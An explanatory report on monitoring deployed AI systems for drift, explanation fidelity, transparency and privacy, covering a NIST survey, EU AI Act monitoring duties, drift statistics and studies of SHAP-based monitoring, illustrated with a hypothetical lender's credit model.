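# Monitoring explainability, transparency and privacy in deployed AI systems

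## What changes after an AI system goes live, and who must watch it

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system after an organisation has put it into at least partial working use. This definition follows Rao, Keller and colleagues in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers now commonly test a system before release, under conditions they control. Once it is in use, its users, the data it receives and often the model itself begin to change, so the earlier test results may no longer apply. Accuracy is an obvious thing to monitor, but an organisation may also have promised, or be required by law, to be able to explain the system's decisions, to describe the system correctly and to keep it from exposing personal data. It can stop meeting any of these obligations even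 if accuracy does not change.

A hypothetical lender scores loan applications with a statistical model and retrains it every quarter on the latest repayment records. Before each new version goes live, staff test it on recent loans whose outcomes they know. The latest version separates good borrowers from bad ones about as well as the previous one did, so they approve it.

Suppose the spring version relied heavily on each applicant's debt relative to income, and the autumn version relies instead on how often the applicant has recently sought credit. People deep in debt tend to apply for more credit, so the two inputs carry much of the same information and swapping them hardly affects accuracy. But the lender still takes the reasons in its refusal letters from a list that a team wrote at launch, with debt at the top. An applicant who gets such a letter, pays off a loan and applies again has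 followed advice based on a model the lender no longer uses.

The lender's documentation is also out of date, though this doesn't make the model less accurate. It describes a model trained on five years of branch loans and used to accept or reject applicants. Since then, the lender has added loans that came through a price-comparison website, and a product team has started using the score to set interest rates. Nobody told the person who maintains the documentation about these changes.

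Privacy failures can be even harder to notice. If one quarter's data includes a few very unusual borrowers, the retrained model may fit their records so closely that it scores them with more confidence than similar people outside the training data. Someone able to query the model could use that difference to work out whether a particular person had borrowed from the lender, an attack known as membership inference. A few records among tens of thousands have no visible effect on average accuracy.

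### The three properties as things to measure

Explainability is the extent to which someone can give a true account of why a system produced a particular output. Explanation fidelity measures how well the account matches what actually drives the output, and explanation stability measures how similar the accounts remain from one period to the next. High stability can be a problem, as it is with the lender's letters, which do not change at all.

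Transparency here means disclosing what data went into the system, what it is for, how well it performs, and where it fails. An auditor can measure transparency by listing the facts the operator should disclose, then counting how many it has disclosed and how many of those still match the system in use.

Privacy depends on how much an outsider can learn about a person from the system. Testers can measure this by attacking the model and recording how much better than guessing they do. Developers can also train the model with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the result.

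Explainability and transparency are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Explainability concerns a single decision by one version of the model, such as why it refused an application in March. Transparency concerns facts that are the same for every applicant, such as what data the model was trained on. A lender could publish its training data and code and still be unable to explain the refusal in March, or it could give each applicant a correct reason without disclosing where its data came from. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introductory page on the EU's law, gives as a reason for having rules that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in hiring.

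### Drift, attributions and counterfactuals

Monitoring compares current data with data from a reference period, an earlier time that the organisation treats as normal. Two kinds of change can make the two sets of data differ.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. It occurs if the comparison website starts sending the lender more young applicants with short credit histories, but a young applicant with a given income and debt repays as reliably as before. Concept drift is a change in the relation itself. If living costs jump, a household may now be more likely to default than one with the same application details last year.

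The lender can see covariate shift in the applications as they arrive. Concept drift is harder to detect because it shows up only when borrowers repay or fail to, perhaps a year or more later, and the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Other AI systems have the same problem. Rao and colleagues cite work by Dolin and colleagues, who note that correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. The usual remedy for either kind of drift is to retrain the model, which is also how the refusal letters became out of date.

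Feature attribution, a common type of explanation, gives each input a share of the responsibility for a model's output. Suppose the average loan applicant scores 600 and one applicant scores 540. An attribution might subtract 45 points for her recent credit applications and 25 for her debt, and add 10 for her income, which accounts for the whole gap of 60. SHAP values, a widely used form of attribution, are calculated by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes, a method borrowed from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The shares depend on the comparison group as well as the model. If the lender recalculates the average with this year's applicants, her attribution can change even though her application and the model have not.

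A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise. For example, a loan applicant might learn that she would have reached the required score of 580 with two fewer credit applications in the past six months. This is more useful to her than a list of each factor's share in the decision, because it points to recourse, the steps she can take to get the loan. But it is also more easily outdated, because it describes one version of the model and the lender may have installed another by the time she has acted on it.

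### How NIST surveyed the field

The NIST report surveys what practitioners find difficult. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers, partly by prompting three language models with the papers' abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops. One was for 33 specialists from federal agencies, and another was for 26 invited experts from universities, companies and civil society. The largest had 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium, who criticised the draft categories. The report counts about 200 outside experts in total. The reading list meanwhile grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

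Six categories came out of this:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operations: does it keep up a consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- security: is it safe from attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

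The report places drift under functionality and transparency under human factors. It lists explainability among the problems common to all six categories, as part of a lack of visibility into how models work internally. Privacy has no category of its own, and the report treats it mainly as something that monitoring may endanger, although a workshop remark listed under compliance raises "disclosure avoidance", the statistician's term for keeping individuals unidentifiable in released data. An organisation that used the six categories as its checklist could complete it without testing whether its model leaks training records.

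Human factors accounted for a larger share of workshop comments than of literature excerpts, and it has the longest list of specific gaps. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean it is relatively underexplored. They conclude that best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring as a whole are still "nascent". Workshop participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor and how. They asked whether anyone had established baselines, how often to re-evaluate, and how monitoring differs from an audit.

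The report is fairly strong evidence that the field has no agreed way to monitor explanations or privacy, since about 200 practitioners had the chance to name one. However, the staff made no recordings, so the quotations come from notes, and nobody measured a live system. The report also focuses mainly on generative AI. It acknowledges that automated monitoring of older kinds of machine learning is an established practice, so a credit-model team may be better equipped than the general verdict implies, at least for monitoring accuracy and drift.

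### Who must monitor what in the European Union

NIST's report is not binding, but the EU's AI Act creates monitoring duties, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's examples of such systems include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

Providers and deployers have different duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Both definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A lender that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. If it buys the model, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

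Providers have the main duty, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Under Article 72, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, they must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how systems perform "throughout their lifetime", to evaluate whether they still comply. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions systems that continue to learn after release as one reason for the duty. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, banks and other financial institutions may add the required elements to monitoring they already run, if it gives equivalent protection.

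Deployers have their own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises, and must also provide explanations. The right to an explanation, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, covers "the main elements of the decision taken" and the system's role in it. This explanation concerns a single decision, and general facts about the system belong in the provider's technical documentation.

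| Duty | Who owes it | What it involves | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data; check continuing compliance | 2 August 2026, on the wording |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow instructions, watch operation, keep logs for at least six months, report risks, inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
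| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision on request | 2 August 2026, on the wording |
| Data protection law | Organisation in charge of the personal data | Protect the data and keep the safeguards under review | Already applies |

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed the high-risk rules. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

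The postponement did not delay post-market monitoring. The amended Article 113, as reproduced from the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the monitoring duty is in Article 72, which belongs to Chapter IX. Recital 40 of the signed version, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, accordingly lists the duty as in force since that date. It counts the change as bringing the duty forward for AI in regulated products.

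In practice, the duty seems to apply to very little before December 2027. The postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, the requirements a provider would check compliance against, and the deployer's obligation to keep logs. The monitoring plan is part of technical documentation that the Act does not yet require. The Commission's guidance on the plan, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027. Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* records that the original Act had called for a binding template by 2 February 2026.

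Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was in service before the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in use from the Act, including Article 72. The Commission or a court might read it differently, and neither Recital 40 nor Recital 41, which covers the monitoring plan, addresses this. Enforcement is thin in any case. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act.

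For the lender, much depends on whether a quarterly retraining counts as a significant change of design. The closest term the Act defines is "substantial modification", which means either a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. Refitting the same model to newer loans looks like routine upkeep, while using the score to set interest rates looks much more like a new purpose.

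Article 2(7) of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force alongside it, so data protection duties already apply, whatever the system's risk class. Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to test their security measures regularly, and Article 35 requires them to review an impact assessment when the risk changes. Neither article prescribes a test for what a trained model reveals about the people in its training data, so the lender has to choose one itself.

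## Detecting drift in data and in explanations

A drift monitor raises an alarm if current data differs from data in a reference period by more than a set amount. Most monitors track the model's inputs, which are available long before the outcomes. Some researchers propose monitoring the model's explanations as well, because these depend on how the model uses its inputs. With enough data, either kind of monitor can detect very small changes, but it is much harder to work out whether a change matters.

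### How a drift monitor works

Suppose the lender wants to monitor its applicants' debt relative to income. The process has five steps:

1. The team picks a reference period, such as the year of applications on which it trained the current model.
2. The monitor collects a current window, such as last week's applications.
3. It computes a statistic, a single number for how much the two sets differ.
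4. It compares the statistic with a threshold that the team chose in advance.
5. If the statistic exceeds the threshold, it sends an alarm to someone who decides whether to investigate, retrain the model or do nothing.

The reference period and the window length affect which changes trigger an alarm. If the reference period covers only the summer, ordinary Christmas borrowing will look like drift. If the team moves the reference period forward every month, a slow change may never trigger an alarm, because each month closely resembles the one before. A short window gives earlier warning than a long one, but it holds fewer records, so chance has a larger effect on the statistic.

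### Three ways to compare old data with new

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic suits numerical inputs. For every possible value x, the monitor works out what share of applicants had a debt ratio of x or less in each period. The statistic is the widest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

F is the share of applicants at or below a given value in the reference period, and G is that share in the current window. If 60% of the reference applicants had a ratio of 0.3 or less and 52% of last week's did, the gap at 0.3 is 0.08. D is also 0.08 if the gap is no wider at any other value. A significance test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that wide if both samples came from the same population. Teams often set the alarm at p < 0.05.

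Jensen–Shannon divergence also works for categories that have no natural order, such as where an application came from. If P and Q are the shares of each category in the two periods, and M is the average of P and Q, then:

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and about 0.69 if the periods have no category in common. If the price-comparison website's share of the lender's applications rises from 50% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.005. Credit-risk teams often use a closely related measure, the population stability index (PSI), which adds up (Q − P) ln(Q/P) over the categories. The PSI for the same change is 0.04, well under the usual alarm level of 0.2.

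Both measures normally cover one input at a time, so they can miss a change in how inputs relate to each other. A third method covers all the inputs together by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, sets out the procedure. The tester takes equal numbers of records from each period, labels the old ones 0 and the new ones 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the accuracy stays near 50%, the same as guessing.

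Whether an accuracy above 50% is suspicious depends on the number of test records, n. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), if the data has not changed, accuracy approximately follows a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). With 10,000 test records, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, so accuracy would exceed about 50.8% by chance only one time in 20. The test works poorly on small datasets because records used for training cannot also be used for testing.

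### Why a significant change may not matter

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) applied all three methods to a public dataset of card transactions with 376 inputs. It used the earliest 354,324 transactions as the reference and split the rest into four windows of 59,054 each.

Testing 376 inputs at the 5% level produces about 19 false alarms per window (376 × 0.05), even if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each input must then reach p < 0.00013 to trigger an alarm, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the window below 5%.

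The correction does not solve a second problem, which comes from the number of records. For samples of size n and m, the KS test is significant at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With Ozechi's sample sizes, the right-hand side is about 0.006. If half of the reference transactions were below $70, the test would raise an alarm when 50.6% of the current ones were. Even after a Bonferroni correction, a gap of 0.01 would be enough to trigger it. With only 200 current records, the gap would have to be nearly 0.1. A significant result in a large sample therefore shows that a difference probably exists, but gives almost no indication of whether it is big enough to affect anyone.

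Ozechi found significant changes in 202 to 264 inputs, depending on the window. Chance alone would produce about 19, so most of the changes were real, but most were also tiny. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.0014 and 0.0018, about the same as when a category's share moves from 50% to 55%. A few inputs changed much more, with KS gaps of up to 0.225, and the classifier separated old transactions from new with 68 to 70% accuracy. An average over hundreds of inputs can hide the few that moved, so an operator with this much data should rank inputs by the size of the change and use significance only to discard changes that chance could explain.

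Ozechi also used the classifier to look for concept drift. He trained it once on the inputs alone and again with the fraud labels added. If the relation between inputs and fraud had changed, the labels should have helped the classifier predict when transactions occurred, but they made no significant difference. However, fraud made up only 3 to 4% of transactions, so a change in what fraud looks like could have had little effect on overall accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence that the relation held steady. The test also needs outcome labels, which live monitors usually lack.

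Small samples can cause false alarms when drift is measured with the population stability index (PSI). In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 inputs, drawing every day's batch from the reference data so that any alarm was false. With the threshold at 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches held 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records and on fewer than two days with 200. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, so at least one of the 14 inputs is likely to exceed 0.2 on any given day.

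A method that rarely raises false alarms may also miss real drift. Of the five methods Singh tried, maximum mean discrepancy almost never raised a false alarm, but it also missed nearly every shift he introduced on purpose. The KS test did best overall. Singh's numbers are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, although he says it greatly reduces false alarms. Testing 14 independent inputs at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm on about half the days, but his uncorrected KS test raised one on fewer than one day in 30. His software may already have been applying a correction.

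### From input drift to explanation drift

Input monitoring does not account for how the model uses each input. If the lender collects applicants' phone types but the model does not use them, a new phone on the market will set off an alarm even though it affects no loan. Monitoring SHAP values avoids this, because an input that never affects the score gets a value of zero.

The SHAP value of input j for one case comes from the Shapley formula:

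φ(j) = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

Here p is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set T of inputs that leaves out j. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in T come before j. The quantity v(T) is the model's average score for cases with this applicant's values on the inputs in T, minus its average score for everyone, so the second bracket is the change in the expected score from learning input j when the inputs in T are already known.

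For example, a simple model might have two inputs and an average score of 600. An applicant's expected score is 550 given only her recent credit applications, 580 given only her debt, and 540 given both. Adding her credit applications first lowers the score by 50, from 600 to 550. Adding them after her debt lowers it by 40, from 580 to 540. Their SHAP value is the average of these two changes, −45. The same calculation gives −15 for debt, and the two values add up to −60, the full difference between her score and the average.

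Many teams average these values over all applicants and check whether the ranking of inputs has changed. *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk study, found a correlation of 0.9959 between the rankings for 2017 and 2018, although one input, the share of available credit that borrowers were using, had a PSI of 0.33 in 2018. The PSI compares 2018 with the earlier training period, while the correlation compares 2018 with 2017, so the two figures don't quite show that explanations stayed the same while data drifted. A ranking of averages is also coarse, because an input can keep its place even if the pattern of whose scores it raises and whose it lowers changes completely.

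Explanations can change because the data changed or because the model did, and monitoring that retrains the model mixes the two effects. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a protocol for separating them. The protocol trains one model on the first three months, keeps it fixed, and generates explanations for its predictions in each of the next 21 months, so any change in those explanations comes from the data. It retrains a second model every month, which adds the effect of model updates. It then compares the monthly averages using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, separately for all transactions, confirmed frauds, and the 1% of transactions with the highest scores.

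### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare the full distributions of SHAP values instead of their averages. They compute SHAP values for held-out data from the training period and for new data, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using the new inputs the same way it used the old ones. Otherwise, the classifier's coefficients indicate which inputs account for the difference.

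In their main example, a model is trained to predict the product of two inputs, each following a standard normal distribution. The inputs are independent at first but have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Neither input's own distribution changes, so the KS test detects no drift in the inputs, even with 50,000 records from each period (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values gives p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

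Knowing one input alone gives no information about the product, because the other is as likely to be positive as negative. Credit arises only when both are known, so each input's SHAP value is half the product. When the inputs are independent, the product is positive half the time. With a correlation of 0.2, they share a sign more often and the product is positive about 56% of the time, so the SHAP values shift upwards even though each input's own distribution is unchanged.

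This shows an advantage over testing inputs one by one, but in Mougan and colleagues' own comparison, a classifier trained on the raw inputs also caught the change, as did monitoring the model's predictions. The stronger evidence for monitoring explanation shift is that it did well in several situations where each alternative failed at least once. When the researchers shifted an input that was irrelevant to the outcome, the input test raised an alarm and the SHAP test did not. In another example, a model adds two inputs, and the new data swaps their ranges. The distribution of the sums stays the same, so monitoring predictions misses the swap, but the SHAP values change.

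They also tried the method on US census data, using a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict who had a commute of more than 20 minutes. California's 2018 data was the hardest to tell from the original and Puerto Rico's was the easiest, mainly because of how the model used citizenship status. The result is plausible, but it does not show that the model's predictions were worse in Puerto Rico.

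### Why concept drift leaves no trace

SHAP values depend on the model and its inputs, not on actual outcomes. Suppose that next year the lender's applicants look just like this year's, but debt has become a weaker sign of default and recent credit applications a stronger one. Because the model and the distribution of its inputs are unchanged, the SHAP values will have the same distribution as before. The scores will be wrong more often, but the explanations won't show this, however much data the lender collects.

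The claims for the method have narrowed accordingly. An earlier paper, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), suggested that the method could be a better indicator of falling performance than existing techniques. It included an example in which SHAP values reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, but the example compares the original model with a second one trained on the new outcomes. The 2023 paper states that the method cannot predict a loss of performance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), a doctoral thesis, presents almost the same example as a negative result. Once the lender has enough new outcomes to train a second model, it can also check the first one's accuracy directly.

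Confidence-based performance estimation, which also works without outcomes, has the same gap. It uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how often the model is right. If a model predicts that three borrowers will repay, and puts their chances of default at 10%, 20% and 40%, it should be right on average in 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 cases out of three, or 77%. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes a simpler version, which uses the fall in average confidence since validation to estimate the fall in accuracy.

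The arithmetic works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about one in five borrowers given a 20% chance of default do default. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), models calibrated on old data frequently lose this property under covariate shift, which is when an operator would want the estimate. Under pure concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the predicted probabilities stay the same, so the estimate does too.

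### The FMMO study

*FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) proposes running several methods together because each one misses something. Its Framework for Model Monitoring and Observability combines a multivariate drift test, confidence-based performance estimation, SHAP rankings and a surrogate (a small decision tree trained to imitate the model). If any of these changes beyond its threshold, the framework calls for an audit.

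The researchers trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees on four real datasets and a synthetic one. They then distorted the test data without retraining the models, either by adding random noise from a normal distribution or by rescaling and shifting each input, a stronger distortion that they tuned to reduce performance. They also tested drift that occurred naturally in one dataset, a US survey of household spending, by training on 2017 to 2019 and testing on 2020, the first year of the pandemic. This gave 22 combinations of data, noise and model. They measured performance by AUC, the percentage chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

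On the synthetic data, the random forest's AUC fell from 94.71 to 84.55, but its top five SHAP inputs and their order did not change. An operator watching only that list would have missed the decline. From results like this, the study concludes that SHAP explanations can show "misleading stability even as model reliability collapses".

The other results give much less support to this conclusion. The top five were completely unchanged in nine of the 22 combinations, but in seven of those nine the AUC fell by less than 1.4 points. For the random forest on household spending, it went from 87.00 to 86.99. Stable explanations are not misleading if the model is performing as well as before. With a drop of more than two points as the test of real damage, the 22 results divide as follows:

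| | Top five SHAP inputs unchanged | Top five changed in membership or order |
|---|---|---|
| AUC fell by more than 2 points | 2 | 9 |
| AUC fell by 2 points or less | 7 | 4 |

On these figures, a monitor that tracked only the top five would have detected nine of the 11 serious drops and raised four alarms in the 11 milder cases. The two-point cut-off is arbitrary, and the 22 results are not independent. Still, they suggest that SHAP rankings carry some information about performance under this kind of noise, but sometimes fail badly.

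The framework raised an alarm in all 22 combinations, including a random forest on German credit data whose AUC was 75.70 both before and after the noise. The surrogate tree alone may account for all of these alarms, since its top five changed in every case. Small decision trees often change structure when refitted to a new sample, even one from the same population. The study includes no test on fresh data without drift, so we can't tell whether that happened here, and a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored just as well. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on catching real drift and that their design risks more false alarms.

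The study's other main finding comes from COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants used to predict reoffending. The researchers added strong drift to age and race, and the random forest's false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it marked as likely to reoffend, rose from 37.84% to 70.39% in the protected group and from 10.17% to 36.17% in the privileged group. Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group. Age was not among the top five SHAP inputs before or after the drift, so the explanations did not show that anything had gone wrong.

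That serious failure affected both groups. The gap between their false positive rates widened from about 28 points to 34, although the privileged group's rate rose more in relative terms, to over three times its earlier level. Zafar and colleagues point out that an operator without outcomes could not compute these rates. But such an operator could count how many people the model flagged in each group. False positives can rise this much with so small a loss of accuracy only if the model also flags many more of the people who do reoffend. If half of the protected group did not reoffend, the share of the group that the model flagged rose by about 28 points, which the operator could have seen from those counts.

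### Explanation drift as an early warning

*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tests whether explanations change before a model fails. Such a test needs cases with no harmful change as well as cases with one, and the study included both. The data were graphs, in which each case is a network of connected points, such as a group of linked payments. The model had a statistical guarantee that its set of candidate answers would contain the right one 90% of the time, and the researchers counted the loss of that guarantee as failure. Before running the main tests, they registered predictions for six kinds of change. They tested each kind 30 times, using a different random seed each time.

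Explanations were expected to give early warning of failure only if the model had a fallback. Suppose a model can recognise a suspicious network by either of two patterns, and the first gradually disappears. Its predictions stay correct as long as the second remains, but its explanations immediately begin to shift from the first pattern to the second. Of 30 models trained the same way, 18 had a good enough fallback, and in one type of gradual change their explanations shifted a median of 20.5 time steps before failure. The explanations of the other 12 gave no useful warning.

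The main monitor, which tracks whether the model still relies on the parts of the network it used at first, raised no false alarms in 30 runs with a harmless change. But when the researchers made the background of the networks denser, the guarantee failed in all 30 runs and the monitor raised no alarm in any of them, because the model was still relying on the same patterns. The monitor was also late to detect one kind of gradual change, so the researchers added a second monitor afterwards. Together, the two monitors gave median warnings of 8 to 14.5 steps across the four gradual changes. The second monitor detected the denser background in 29 of 30 runs, but there was one false alarm in ten harmless runs set aside for checking.

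Szandala and Raczkowski introduced a gradual change into real Bitcoin transaction data, and the main monitor gave a median of 27 steps' warning of it, with no false alarms in 15 control runs. The data also contains a real event, the sudden closure of a darknet market, after which the model missed many illicit transactions. No monitor that worked without labels warned of it. Nobody has yet tested the method on a gradual, naturally occurring failure in this kind of data.

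### After the alarm

After a drift alarm, someone still has to work out what happened. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of practitioners, found that teams detect shifts easily but struggle to tell a technical fault from a harmless change. A drop in applications from one region could be caused by a broken data feed or a public holiday. Teams usually ask an analyst who knows the business, which makes the response hard to automate. Retraining automatically after each alarm is risky because the new model may fit a pattern that disappears a month later.

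*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from J.P. Morgan, applies the Shapley formula to changes in the population instead of to one applicant's inputs. If a bank's approval rate rises, the method divides the rise among changes such as a larger share of applicants in work, or a smaller share of working applicants earning under $50,000. It takes these groups from the branches of a decision tree and reports how much of the rise these changes don't explain.

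In a test on breast cancer records, a model's predicted rate of malignancy was 25.3 points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. Bewley and colleagues accounted for all but 0.4% of the difference, mostly by a higher share of cases with low readings on one cell measurement. An analyst at the lender could use the same method to trace a jump in approvals to applicants from the comparison website. The analyst would not know whether the lender was right to approve them until their repayments fell due.

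## Testing whether feature attributions still describe the model

A monitor that tracks SHAP values can show that explanations have changed, but not whether they are right. Testing that requires altering the inputs identified as important and measuring how much the model's output changes.

### A stable ranking can be wrong

Suppose the lender ranks inputs by how often the model's decision trees split on them. Debt comes first and income second in both the spring and autumn versions, so explanation stability is perfect. Both versions also give a score of 540 to an applicant with high debt and low income.

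The team now replaces her debt and income with a typical applicant's. The spring model's score for her rises to 594, but the autumn model's rises only to 543. The ranking has not changed, because the autumn trees split on debt and income as often as before. But it no longer describes the model, because each of those splits now changes the score by a fraction of a point, and most of her low score comes from her recent credit applications.

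Fidelity can also be high when stability is low, because a correct explanation has to change when a retrained model relies on different inputs.

### The intervention test

The lender's check on debt and income is a small version of a standard test:

1. Take a case and the k inputs that its explanation ranks highest.
2. Replace those inputs with typical values, such as the medians in the training data, and leave the rest alone.
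3. Score the altered case with the same model.
4. Work out how far the score moved.
5. Do the same with k inputs picked at random, and average both results over many cases.

If x is the original case and x′ the altered one, the movement is:

relative score change = |score(x′) − score(x)| / |score(x) + ε|

ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The applicant's result is 54/540 = 0.10 in spring and 3/540 = 0.006 in autumn. If two random inputs also move the autumn score by about 0.006, the ranking is no better than a random list. The test doesn't require repayment records, so the lender could run it on last week's applications.

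Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, tested SHAP attributions on models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by land and sea. Replacing the five inputs with the highest SHAP values changed the predicted probability of air freight by an average of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five random inputs. They retrained each of six models 20 times, and the SHAP ranking beat all 20 random orderings in every run.

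Replacing inputs with their averages is a weak point of the test. Of the 47 inputs in the freight data, 43 are yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the destination is Zambia, and their averages are fractions. No real shipment has a value of 0.07 for Zambia, so the test partly measures how the model reacts to impossible cases. Balfaqih and Arief also tried drawing replacements at random from the training data. This gave similar results (19.3 points against 5.9), but it could mark one shipment as going to two countries.

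When most inputs barely matter, an explanation can do many times better than randomly chosen inputs and still miss much of what drives the score. It therefore helps to compare the explanation with a freshly generated one as well.

### Fidelity on drifting fraud data

Ozechi made both comparisons on the card transactions he had tested for drift, using the reference period as the training period. His fraud detector is an Isolation Forest, which learns without fraud labels. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to transactions that end up alone after only a few splits.

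The explanation method ExIFFI follows a transaction down each tree. At each split, it scores the input used there by dividing the number of training records before the split by the number on the transaction's side after it. If a split of 1,000 records leaves 10 on the transaction's side, the input scores 100, while if it leaves 900, the input scores about 1.1. The method adds up each input's scores over all the trees and scales the totals to sum to one.

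The static model was trained once, on data from the training period. Four other models were each trained on a single later window. A third group, which the paper's methods section does not describe, was retrained for each window on all the data up to that point. The table gives the average relative change in score after replacing five inputs with their training-period medians.

| Model and explanation | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
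|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 |
| Trained on window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 |
| Trained on window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 |
| Trained on window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 |
| Trained on window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 |
| Updated model, fresh explanation | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Updated model, static model's explanation | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
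| Updated model, five random inputs | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The explanations contain real information. Replacing one input selected using ExIFFI moved the score 23.8 times as far as replacing one at random, and replacing 20 moved it 12.2 times as far as replacing 20 at random.

Ozechi's main finding is that the static model's fidelity fell by 9%, from 0.0349 to 0.0317. He gives no confidence intervals and did not repeat the training with other random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to chance. The model trained on window 2 lost 13% of its fidelity between windows 1 and 2, more than the static model lost over the whole period, and then partly recovered.

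The table also gives a reason to doubt that the static model's explanations were ageing. The model trained on window 4 had its lowest result on window 4 and its highest on window 1, the window furthest from its training data. If distance from the training data caused the decline, the order should be reversed. The later transactions themselves probably lowered the figure for every fixed model, perhaps because their values were closer to the medians that replaced them.

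Another possible cause is the fixed choice of five inputs. The top five received 18% of the static model's total attribution in window 1 and 17% in window 4. If the top five receive less attribution, and replacing them then moves the score less, the explanation is still accurate. The published percentages are too rounded to show how much of the 9% this accounts for.

The comparison between old and fresh explanations is more useful to the lender, whose refusal letters still rely on a list from launch. The static model's explanations kept most of their value for the updated models but were consistently worse than fresh ones. They moved the updated models' scores 72% to 77% as far as fresh explanations, and did about 14 to 16 times better than random inputs.

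The gap was already present at the first update and did not widen as drift accumulated. If each updated model's training data included the current window, the share of new transactions in that data rose from 14% at the first update to 40% at the last, with almost no effect on the gap. Much of the gap may therefore come from retraining itself, since an Isolation Forest makes random splits and a second one trained on identical data would have somewhat different explanations. Ozechi did not train a second model on the same data to check this.

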